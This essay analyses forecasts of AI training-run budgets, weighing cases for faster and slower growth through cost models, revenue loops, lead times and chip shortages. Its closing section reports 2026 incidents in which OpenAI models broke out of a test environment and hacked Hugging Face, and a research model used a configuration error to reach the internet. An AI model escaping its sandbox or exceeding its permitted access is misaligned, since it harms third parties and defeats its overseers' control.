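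The option to invest later can also delay spending. In *GATE* (2025), a model that computes an optimal path of AI investment, uncertainty about what additional compute will automate can lower the overall level of investment. Falling hardware prices are another reason to wait. If they halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, a training run that costs $100 billion today will cost $50 billion in 2.5 years. With an expected payoff of $140 billion, a company would gain $40 billion by acting now and $90 billion by waiting, ignoring interest and lost sales and assuming no competitor does it first.

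### Rivals and shared danger

The threat of losing the prize to a rival can lead a company to spend sooner, even when its belief in success hasn't changed. In the last example, the company should act now if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that a competitor will take the whole prize while it waits. Below that, waiting for cheaper hardware is worth the risk.

Competition also reduces each company's expected share of the prize. In the standard textbook contest, each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize has an expected value of $700 billion, two equal rivals each spend $175 billion, three each spend $156 billion, and ten each spend $63 billion. Total spending rises from $350 billion with two rivals to $630 billion with ten. Forecasts of the largest training run depend on what one company spends, so adding competitors to this contest would lower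 those forecasts.

Economists who study patent races also consider the danger of the technology itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all of them. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model with three companies, 18 months pass between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would extend this period to 69 months.

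In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Removing the contest for the prize before changing anything else closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, it closes 69%. When Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, these figures fall to 65% and 44%.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because the speed of the race is an input to the model. Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would devote half of their compute to research, and took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. The model also describes how a company divides its compute between customers, research and safety, while total compute doubles every six months regardless. It supports the view that rivalry pushes companies towards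 research, but it can't be used to estimate how many dollars rivalry adds to a training budget.

An unsafe system could also cost its developer more than the price of the run. Filan pointed out that a run with a high existential risk would not be worth doing at any price. Cotra answered that she didn't expect the relevant actors to be so altruistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the race between two companies as a real-options problem, gives the payoff of the company that deploys first as:

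*leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I*

V is the value of the system, S is the second company's market share, and π is the probability that the system is aligned, meaning it does what its developers intend. D is the loss from a catastrophe, and I is the investment. The formula assumes that the investment produces a working system, so a company deciding on a training run would also have to allow for the chance that it doesn't.

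If V is $1.4 trillion, S is zero, π is 90%, D is $15 trillion and I is $100 billion, the expected gain is $1.26 trillion and the expected loss is $1.5 trillion. After paying for the investment, the company would be $340 billion worse off on average, so it should not go ahead.

But if a rival is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, the company gets nothing from the market by abstaining and still faces the expected loss of $1.5 trillion. Going ahead leaves it $1.16 trillion better off than abstaining. The possible catastrophe, however large, does not affect the decision because it is the same in both cases.

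This result depends on the rival being certain to proceed and no safer than the company itself. If one company's holding back would lead the other to do the same, or if two systems were more dangerous than one, the danger would again matter to the company's decision. Gan describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two companies respond to each other's choices under a common risk of disaster. They race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high. Slowing down is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities.

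The $15 trillion figure also depends on the company counting losses to other people. Shareholders in a $1 trillion company can lose at most $1 trillion. If D is $1 trillion, the expected loss is only $100 billion, and the company would go ahead even without a rival. The expected loss from a catastrophe substantially reduces a private budget only if the people in charge care about harm to others, fear for their own lives, or face a government that makes them pay for the harm.

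### Spending more or less than the rational sum

The formula gives a benchmark for the disagreement over "irrational" spending. The reader of Cotra's draft expected some overspending, while Cotra thought underspending more likely. The reader argued that a company that pays for a run out of its budget for exploration or altruism doesn't need to earn the money back on schedule, so it could spend more than the expected payoff.

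Some tournament forecasters who argued that spending would be lower suspected that its recent growth came from a desire for status and that companies would soon recognize their mistake. Forecasters also raised the possibility that companies had spent too little a few years earlier but were now reaching diminishing returns, so cheaper hardware would mostly offset the desire for bigger models.

People disagree about how much to spend partly because they don't specify whose payoff counts. Cotra told Filan that some critics found her eventual budgets of around $1 trillion startlingly high, while others thought them far below what would be rational for transformative AI. If a project has a 10% chance of producing a surplus of $28 trillion, the world as a whole should pay up to $2.8 trillion for it. A company that would capture 5% of the surplus should pay no more than $140 billion. If a quarter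 of the surplus went to the United States, its government could justify $700 billion, before allowing for the danger.

Risk aversion lowers the budget, even by the company's own standard. Cotra thought people were "pretty risk averse at these sums". Consider a company worth $1 trillion that would be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles or halves its value. For a 50% chance at $1.4 trillion, it would pay at most about $480 billion, rather than the expected value of $700 billion. For a 10% chance, it would pay about $90 billion rather than $140 billion. Risk aversion therefore cuts the budget by roughly a third, which is small compared with the fiftyfold range in the probability of success.

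Capital is a harder limit, but only when a company thinks success is fairly likely. On Cotra's assumptions about cash and borrowing, a large technology company in 2019 could have raised $150–600 billion for such a project. At a 5% share, a 10% chance of success justifies spending $140 billion, just below that range, while a 50% chance justifies $700 billion, more than the company could have raised. As the company's estimate of its chances rises, its budget therefore depends less on that estimate and more on the terms that lenders and investors offer.

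Cotra's treatment of cheap training runs allows for underspending. She gave less weight to the possibility that a transformative model could already be trained for very little, because someone would probably have done it. She found it very unlikely that nobody had if the cost was $1 million, but was indifferent at $30 billion, even though she thought somebody should have tried. If a company could capture $1.4 trillion from success, about a 2% chance of succeeding would justify spending $30 billion. Cotra was therefore allowing that no one with the money saw even that chance, or that someone saw it and did not act. People who expected transformative AI within about five years told her that she still assumed markets were too efficient.

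Company leaders' beliefs about what is at stake in the AI race could push spending well above the expected profit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the leaders of frontier AI companies believe the winner will in effect decide the fate of humanity, and that the advantage of being first drives R&D above what it would be without fierce competition. A leader with that belief may value winning at far more than the company could ever earn. Founders can act on it with their own money and with whatever control they have over the company's. But they need outside capital for a run costing hundreds of billions, and a lender who expects only interest gains nothing from the power that winning might bring.

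## The case for faster growth

People who expect faster growth think AI will raise both training budgets and the ceiling on them. Better models bring in revenue, and a company that earns enough from one model can pay for a larger training run without borrowing. Better models also raise economic output, which lifts a ceiling set as a share of GDP. Cotra's GDP-share forecast leaves out both effects. In that forecast, budgets double every two years and the ceiling rises with an economy that grows 3% a year, regardless of AI's revenue or its effect on output.

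### Revenue that pays for the next run

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projects revenue for the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. He measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. In his forecast, global capacity grows 2.25x a year, from 10 million in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The leading company's share grows about 1.5x a year, from around 5% to between 15% and 20%, so its compute grows 3.4x a year. Since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, the company's spending needs to grow only 2.4x a year.

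| Leading company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

Through 2025, investors have to cover part of the computing bill. From 2026, customers cover all of it, though not necessarily salaries. Dean's summary says revenue and cost both grow around 3x a year, but in his yearly figures revenue grows 3.3x and cost 2.6x. His quarterly cost figures for 2027 add up to $120 billion, which would make cost growth 2.7x.

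The largest training run in the scenario lasts from April 2026 to March 2027 and uses 36% of the company's compute. At Dean's spending figures, the run costs about $15 billion, whereas Cotra's path would allow about $2 billion. Two further rounds of training in 2027 each add half as many FLOP as that run, because the company moves its chips to experiments and data generation. Its total spending keeps rising after the cost of a single run levels off.

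Dean warns that his projections of how the company uses its compute depend heavily on the scenario's rapid progress. The revenue forecast starts from only two yearly figures for OpenAI, $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumes that businesses will pay for AI that can fill in for a remote worker. Dean cites FutureSearch research that found no company has grown from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in as little as four years, although the record time has been falling.

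The company's share of the world's chips can't keep rising at this pace either. A 20% share growing 1.5x a year would reach 100% within four years. Once the share stops rising, the company's compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock. Even if the stock kept growing at 2.25x a year, the company's spending would grow 1.6x a year instead of 2.4x, which is still faster than Cotra's 1.41x.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, carried a similar projection to 2030 in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the largest training cluster to become ten times as powerful every two years. It would grow from about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, costing tens of billions of dollars, to about 100 million in 2030, costing more than $1 trillion. The 2030 cluster would use around 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity production. Aschenbrenner thought revenue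 would attract the investment. For example, if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers bought an AI add-on for $100 a month, the add-on would bring in more than $100 billion a year.

The $1 trillion projection requires growth close to the historical rate. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 cost about $500 million in 2022, so cluster costs would have to grow 2.6x a year to reach $1 trillion in 2030. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of training runs grew 2.4x a year.

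Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars is the purchase price of the hardware. If the cluster lasts three years, a 90-day run on it would have an amortised cost of about $83 billion, or 0.3% of US GDP, which is well under Cotra's ceiling of 1%. The two disagree much more about how fast spending will grow, as Cotra's path reaches only about $6 billion in 2030.

The case for faster growth is weakest in assuming that each cluster will earn enough to justify one ten times as powerful. That has to happen three times from 2024 to 2030. If each step had an 80% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be 51%. Power stations also take years to build, even when the money is available.

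### Waking up to what AI is worth

Investors can fund more spending before revenue arrives if they become convinced that it is coming. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models how quickly AI could go from doing some human work to doing nearly all of it. In the model, spending speeds up once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic value.

In a simplified example in the report, Davidson supposes that, with 2020 algorithms, a fairly weak AI system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and a system able to do virtually all cognitive tasks takes 10^36. Spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, while price-performance and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%. These rates add up to 110% a year, so closing the gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 13 years.

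Over those years, the budget for the largest run grows 43-fold, for example from $1 billion to $43 billion. If waking up doubled the growth rate of spending to 60%, the gap would close in ten years and the budget would reach about $370 billion, more than 1% of US GDP today.

Davidson's estimate of what AI could be worth helps explain why spending on training might grow faster. World GDP is about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it goes to workers. AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn from them, would therefore be worth about $10 trillion a year. By "readily" he means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. Even 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year.

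Investors might respond to much smaller revenues. In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that if a model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year, it could help convince developers and their backers of AI's potential.

They might also respond late. Davidson notes that economic signs can appear long after the capabilities behind them. If spending sped up only when AI was halfway across the gap, the final budget in the example would be about $127 billion instead of $370 billion. The result depends on how much of the gap is left when spending speeds up, and Davidson considers the size of the whole gap very uncertain.

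### What ten times the compute earns

Whether revenue can sustain faster growth depends on how much more a developer earns when it trains a larger model. Davidson and Dean give widely different numbers for this.

Davidson found estimates that the value added by AI was doubling roughly every two years, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold in the same time. He did not know how reliable the estimates were. In Dean's forecast, revenue grows 3.3x a year and compute 3.4x, so a tenfold increase in compute goes with a ninefold increase in revenue, compared with the doubling of value in Davidson's numbers.

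If a developer always spends a quarter of its revenue on its largest training run, and its revenue doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, the budget for that run doubles from $5 billion to $10 billion. At Davidson's rates, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together mean that each dollar buys 2.2 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) after a year. The developer's next model would therefore have about 4.5 times as much effective compute.

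1. If revenue doubles for every tenfold increase in effective compute, the new model raises revenue by 57%, to $63 billion. The next training budget is $16 billion.
2. That budget is 57% larger than the last one and each dollar again goes 2.2 times as far, so effective compute grows 3.5x. Revenue rises by 46%, to $91 billion, and the budget to $23 billion.
3. The third model raises revenue by 42%, to $130 billion, and the budget to $33 billion.

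The loop keeps turning, but more slowly each time. If revenue instead quadruples for every tenfold increase in effective compute, the loop speeds up.

| | Budget if revenue doubles per tenfold increase | Budget if revenue quadruples per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| After one year | $16 billion | $25 billion |
| After two years | $23 billion | $68 billion |
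| After three years | $33 billion | $205 billion |

In the long run, growth in the budget approaches:

*budget growth = e × (price-performance growth + algorithmic growth) ÷ (1 − e)*

Here *e* is the percentage by which revenue rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and all growth rates are continuous. If revenue doubles with each tenfold increase in effective compute, *e* is 0.30 and budget growth settles at 41% a year, which matches Cotra's pace of doubling every two years. If revenue quadruples with each tenfold increase, *e* is 0.60 and the budget multiplies by almost 3.4 each year. For budgets to triple every year on revenue alone, each tenfold increase would have to multiply revenue by about 3.8.

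A loop between revenue and compute is therefore not enough to guarantee faster growth than the GDP-share forecast. With Davidson's rough numbers, the loop only matches the forecast, and even that is generous because the numbers leave out better algorithms. With Dean's numbers, the loop easily exceeds the forecast. Competition could weaken the loop further, because customers may keep most of the value if several developers sell similar models.

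Outside investors can raise the training budget in every year. If they let the developer spend half its revenue on the run instead of a quarter, the budget doubles, and the larger model brings in some extra revenue. But the long-run growth rate stays the same, because the share of revenue doesn't appear in the formula for it. Investors can keep growth above that rate only by putting in a larger share every year.

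### The wages at stake

Epoch AI's 2024 report was mostly about how large a training run could physically be by 2030. Epoch AI estimated about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times what GPT-4 used. A three-month run of that size would need about 30 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI expected to cost around $200 billion, or half that if the run took six months. If the chips lasted three years, the three-month run's share of their cost would be about $17 billion, three times the 2030 figure on Cotra's path.

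Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and the cluster would cost a third of 1% of that. If AI could effectively replace human labour, it would make economic sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of those wages.

Epoch AI also estimated what it would be worth to bring automation forward. The calculation treats consumption as constant until mass automation arrives and unlimited afterwards. It then asks how much consumption people would give up every year to have automation in 20 years instead of 30:

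*share of consumption kept = (1 − 0.98^21) ÷ (1 − 0.98^31) = 0.74*

A discount factor of 0.98 means that people value each year 2% less than the one before. They would give up 26% of their consumption, which is nearly $5 trillion a year in the United States.

Unlimited consumption is an extreme assumption, and the calculation also assumes that the spending is certain to bring automation forward. If the spending had only a 10% chance of doing so and otherwise made no difference, people would give up 2.6% of consumption, or about $480 billion a year. That is still almost 2% of the US GDP used in these figures, though it would have to cover all AI investment, not just one training run.

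The stronger objection is that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP may be far too small to automate all tasks. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment, assumes by default that this would take about 3 × 10^36 FLOP with 2025 algorithms, a figure Epoch AI based on Cotra's work. For the 2030 run to be enough, algorithms would have to become more than ten million times as efficient. The run would more likely have to pay for itself by automating part of people's work. Epoch AI called it "at least plausible" that companies or governments would pay for runs of this size, but left a full analysis to others.

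### What a planner would spend

*GATE* calculates how much the world should invest to gain the value of automated labour. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and algorithms. The resulting compute trains AI systems and runs them as digital workers, which add to output. Part of that output is reinvested. A planner chooses how much the world consumes and invests each year to make people as well off as possible over time.

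*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) simulates a planner who chooses how much to invest in AI. The optimal investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 125 times actual spending, which the simulation sets at about $200 billion at the start.

Much of the money would go toward expanding the supply of chips quickly, which Epoch AI assumes is very expensive. With the default settings, doubling the world's stock of AI computing power in one year costs ten times the normal price of the added chips, and tripling it costs 39 times the normal price. The planner pays anyway because each year of delay means losing so much output.

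In *GATE*, the planner also invests heavily while AI still adds little to output, because investors expect a vast return later. This makes GATE a poor guide to what a company could finance from revenue. The planner can pay for data centres by cutting everyone's consumption, whereas a company has to find people willing to fund them.

Epoch AI says plainly that GATE's results are not its forecasts. Potlogea and Ho still take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. They looked for an explanation by adding two obstacles to the model:

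- Developers may not capture all the benefits of their research. This alone barely changed investment in 2025. But the adjustment applies only to research, so the planner still counts the full benefit of the chips it buys.
- Investors may be unsure how much AI can automate. Potlogea and Ho gave them a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could do everything. With both obstacles in place, investment fell to about 15% of world output.

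They could not fully explain the remaining gap. They suggest, among other reasons, that investors may fear future regulation or taxes on high profits, be reluctant to act on unfamiliar risks, or see flaws in the model.

There is good reason to suspect flaws in the default simulation, which also has the world economy growing 23% in 2027. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were astonished by that figure, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely. Because the same simulation produces the high investment, it is hard to reject the growth figure and still rely on the investment figure.

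The result depends mainly on the assumption that investors are certain about automation. By default, GATE's investors know that every task will eventually be automated and how much compute it will take. Even when they are unsure, the simulation always reaches the highest level of automation they had thought possible. The model also leaves out competition between companies, and it has no interest rates that could rise as developers borrowed more.

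GATE's investment also covers far more than one training run. When GATE launched, Epoch AI put the default investment at nearly $20 trillion a year. If the leading company gets a fifth of the resulting compute and uses a fifth of that for training, as in Dean's forecast for late 2027, about $800 billion a year would go to its training runs. A single run costing that much would exceed 2% of US GDP, but GATE's total would need to be only three times too high for the run to fit under Cotra's ceiling.

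### A ceiling that rises with AI

Faster economic growth raises a ceiling of 1% of GDP, but this matters little until spending reaches the ceiling. Suppose budgets triple every year and AI raises GDP growth from 3% to 12% for the three years before budgets reach the ceiling. The ceiling would be 29% higher than with 3% growth, but budgets would grow by that much in less than three months.

Faster GDP growth matters much more once budgets have reached the ceiling, because they can then grow only as fast as GDP. If spending tripled every year and reached Cotra's ceiling in 2030, the largest run would cost $1 trillion in 2041 with 12% GDP growth and in 2037 with 20% growth, rather than in 2073.

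GATE produces growth rates like these. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. When they add their two obstacles and also prevent workers from moving to other tasks, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

But AI that powerful would already have much of the effect that defines transformative AI, so people forecasting when transformative AI will arrive can't assume that it has already enlarged the budget for training it. For most of the time before it arrives, the ceiling would rise at close to its ordinary rate, and any faster growth in budgets would have to come from revenue or from investors who expect revenue.

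## The case for slower growth

In 2022, the largest known training runs still cost millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. That year, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of the largest AI experiment of 2024. Their median forecast for spending after that was a doubling every 8.4 years, or growth of less than 10% a year.

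### A modest multiplier

Hadshar describes how many of the forecasters started with the cost of a large run at the time and multiplied it by a small number. Some teams thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and $35 million is 3.5 times that. Forecasters with higher estimates picked a sum that somebody could plausibly afford one day, such as a company's budget or a megaproject's share of GDP, and assumed spending would climb quickly towards it, much as Cotra had.

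Forecasters who choose a multiplier don't have to state the growth rate they expect, and a multiplier that seems large can imply very slow growth. A tenfold increase over the 26 years to 2050 is only 9% a year, while doubling every two years over the same period would multiply spending by about 8,000.

The teams gave several reasons for expecting little growth. Meta and Google were cutting costs. Recent DeepMind results suggested that language models were short of data, which was a reason to train smaller ones. Developers could also build on models they had already trained, and cheaper chips and better algorithms offset much of the need to spend more. Some forecasters thought it unwise to run one experiment for more than a few months. If a developer could also use only a limited number of chips at once, this would limit the cost of each run. Others expected developers to assemble AI systems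 from separately trained parts, so total spending could rise a great deal while each run stayed small. Unlike the other arguments, this one would hold even if money and data were plentiful.

Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. The chance that someone can afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050 is 46% with Cotra's own inputs and 20% with the superforecasters'. But the inputs for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress all changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from spending.

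| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

By 2050 the largest run on Cotra's path costs about $500 billion, 3.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) more than the superforecasters' $300 million. The superforecasters also expect hardware prices to fall more slowly, which widens the gap in affordable compute by a little over one OOM. Their faster algorithmic progress works in the other direction, but the question on it covered only image recognition up to 2030. Hadshar slowed their rate by a factor of 1.7 to allow for this, and the results hardly changed. Lower spending therefore seems to explain most of the fall from 46% to 20%. Even in the superforecasters'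 high-end forecasts, spending doubles only every 6.7 years. Combining these with their most optimistic forecasts for hardware and algorithms raises the chance to just 32%.

*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with inputs that Epoch AI extrapolated from past trends. The tournament's 90% interval for yearly growth in spending doesn't overlap with Epoch AI's 80% interval. The forecasters stopped updating in October 2022, when it was unclear what OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. By 2023, Epoch AI's cost estimates had already exceeded the forecasters' figure for 2024.

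### How Epoch AI slowed the trend

In Epoch AI's 2023 extrapolation, the cost of the largest run passes $233 billion in 2032 on trend, or in 2040 after an adjustment for slower growth. Epoch AI arrived at the slower growth rate in four steps:

1. It fitted one trend to 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, and another to 25 systems since 2015 that used unusually large amounts of compute. Costs grew by 0.49 OOM a year in the first group and 0.2 in the second. A blend of the two gave 0.39.
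2. At 0.39 OOM a year, one run would cost $200 billion in about 2035. Epoch AI thought this more than 10% likely but not more than 50%, so its best guess for growth had to be lower. Alphabet's entire revenue in 2021 was $258 billion.
3. Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025. The researchers Lohn and Musser had also pointed out that, at the pace they measured, a single run would cost as much as US GDP before 2030. Epoch AI found that implausible too, and cut the blended rate by a quarter, to 0.3.
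4. To defer more strongly to Cotra, it then cut the blended rate by half instead of a quarter, which gave 0.2.

Epoch AI says it chose the size of both cuts by intuition. It also raised the starting cost for 2025 from the $60 million the trend gives to $380 million, which makes the forecast date earlier. If growth stayed at 0.49 OOM a year from that higher start, the cost would pass $233 billion in late 2030. The assumed slowdown therefore delays the forecast date by eight or nine years.

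The 2040 date is a weak check on Cotra's forecast because Epoch AI was already using her ceiling, and these cuts moved its growth rate closer to hers. Step 2 is also partly circular, since Epoch AI lowered the growth rate in part because a $200 billion run by 2035 seemed too soon.

Early outliers flatten the trend line for the largest systems. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, cost an estimated $1.5 million to train, and no system in the data cost more for about four years. If this trend and the faster one for all systems had both continued, the average system would have cost as much as a large one by about the start of 2026. Epoch AI recognized that the two trends couldn't both continue, but still took the slower one as evidence that cost growth for the largest systems was slowing. It also expected growth to exceed 0.3 OOM a year for a while once AI was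 clearly affecting the economy.

### Longer waits between rounds of investment

In 2025 Epoch AI proposed a mechanism that would slow spending even if investors kept their faith in AI. It expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to spend more. Scaling compute a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times as much. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so scaling up from there by that factor would cost around $10 trillion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

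Each round then takes at least as long as its lead time, the time between planning a model and deploying it. Lead times grow with the size of the investment because bigger projects need things that take longer to build.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
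| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time rises by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects one around 2035. Growth over the decade would then average about 1.5x a year, close to the 1.41x in Cotra's forecast.

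The delay reaches five years only if investors wait for the results of each round before paying for the next. If a developer orders its next data centre before builders finish the last one, a longer lead time only postpones each delivery. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so an extra year for each adds 1.8 years, and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2032. Developers do order ahead to some extent. Anthropic, for example, has contracts for computing capacity up to 2036.

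Epoch AI concedes that investors might not wait, for example if benchmarks became a good guide to a model's economic value. Lead times might also shrink. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is typical, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. But Meta's Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI also gives only a rough estimate, about a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, and considers four months plausible. At four months, overlapping orders would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by only about seven months.

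Lead times limit how fast a developer's total stock of chips can grow, but training compute can grow faster than the stock for a while. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, a stock that grows 2.2x a year in dollars grows about 3.1x in computing power. For training compute to grow 5x, its share of the stock has to rise 1.6x a year. Starting from 20%, the share would reach 32% after one year, 52% after two and 84% after three, which would leave very little for customers and experiments. While the share rises, the cost of training would grow about 3.5x a year. The cost of individual runs can therefore grow quickly while growth in a developer's total budget slows.

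### When capex has to double every year

Developers can also grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its computing power every year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If those rates held and Anthropic grew as fast as OpenAI, their joint share would rise from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

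After that, the two companies can grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that 4x yearly growth in compute would then require AI capex to more than double every year. If the world's stock of compute quadruples each year, the amount that the industry installs each year must quadruple too. The growth in capex that this requires is:

*yearly growth in capex = yearly growth in compute ÷ yearly improvement in computing per dollar*

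AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so for compute to grow 4x a year, capex would have to grow 3.1x (4 ÷ 1.3). The improvement was apparently larger in 2025, since the industry installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024 while hyperscalers increased capex by about 70%. That is 1.6 times as much compute per dollar, but even at that rate capex would have to grow 2.5x a year.

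Epoch AI starts from AI capex of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world GDP and 3% of US GDP. Doubling every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of US GDP. Epoch AI thinks capex could grow this fast only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Capex already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so further growth would depend increasingly on how much they can borrow.

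The argument is strong against 4x growth in compute, but it bears less on the cost of a single run. A $10 billion training run is 1% of $1 trillion in capex, so its cost could grow tenfold without an increase in total capex. At Cotra's pace, that would take almost seven years. Developers would have to concentrate more of the world's chips on a few runs, and the limits on their share of those chips would apply long before one run used most of them.

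### Growing on a flat budget

The stock of chips would keep growing even if capex stopped growing. Suppose the world's stock triples in one year, from one unit to three, and capex then stays flat. If the money that bought two units that year buys 30% more computing each year, it adds 2.6 units in the next year, then 3.4, then 4.4. After three years the stock is 13.4 units, more than four times what it was when capex levelled off, assuming nobody retires old chips. Growth slows from 3x a year to about 1.5x, and it keeps slowing towards the rate at which chips improve.

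The amortised cost of training can also keep rising after capex levels off. Suppose capex grows 70% a year until it reaches $1 trillion, and chips last three years. The industry's yearly hardware cost is then a third of its capex over the past three years, or about $645 billion in the year capex reaches $1 trillion. If capex stays at that level, the yearly cost rises to $863 billion the next year and $1 trillion the year after. A slowdown in capex could therefore take about two years to show up fully in the cost of training runs.

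Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stop if compute growth slows, because companies can keep doing research and training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

### Paying more for the same chips

Chip shortages can limit compute even when a developer has the money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, produced one to two million H100s in 2024. According to Epoch AI, investments of $300 billion could require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, mainly because the manufacturing equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

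AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which very few companies make, so a memory shortage can delay finished chips even when processors are available. The chips then need electricity. Colossus required around 300 megawatts, and a data centre ten times as large would need more than a gigawatt. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. The scarcest input limits how fast training can grow, so spending more on the others doesn't help.

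When supply can't keep up with demand, some of the extra money only raises prices. For small changes, the split depends on how strongly supply responds:

*share of extra spending that buys more computing = s ÷ (1 + s)*

Here *s* is the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%. If suppliers can't increase production, *s* is zero and all the extra money goes into higher prices. If *s* is one, half buys more computing, and if *s* is three, three quarters does. Supply responds little within a few months and much more over five years, once new factories and power plants are running. A sudden jump in budgets therefore buys less computing than the same increase spread over several years.

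There were signs of this in 2026. By May, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, most likely because of Anthropic and OpenAI. After a 30% rise, a training run that used to cost $54 million to rent would cost $70 million, and a developer that increased its budget by 50% would get only 15% more computing.

Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly two to four times the rental prices that Denain and Wu used. The real rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

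A shortage that raises the price of compute can look like faster growth in dollar budgets, because the same training run costs more. But each dollar buys less compute, so the shortage means slower growth for forecasts of when someone can train transformative AI. A company with enough money can still outbid others, so the largest run may keep growing while smaller developers go without.

### Pauses in training

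In 2026 developers also held back training that they could afford. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused this training for two weeks for models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller-scale training continued. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives OpenAI's published explanation that "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet new security standards, with no mention of a shortage of money.

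OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

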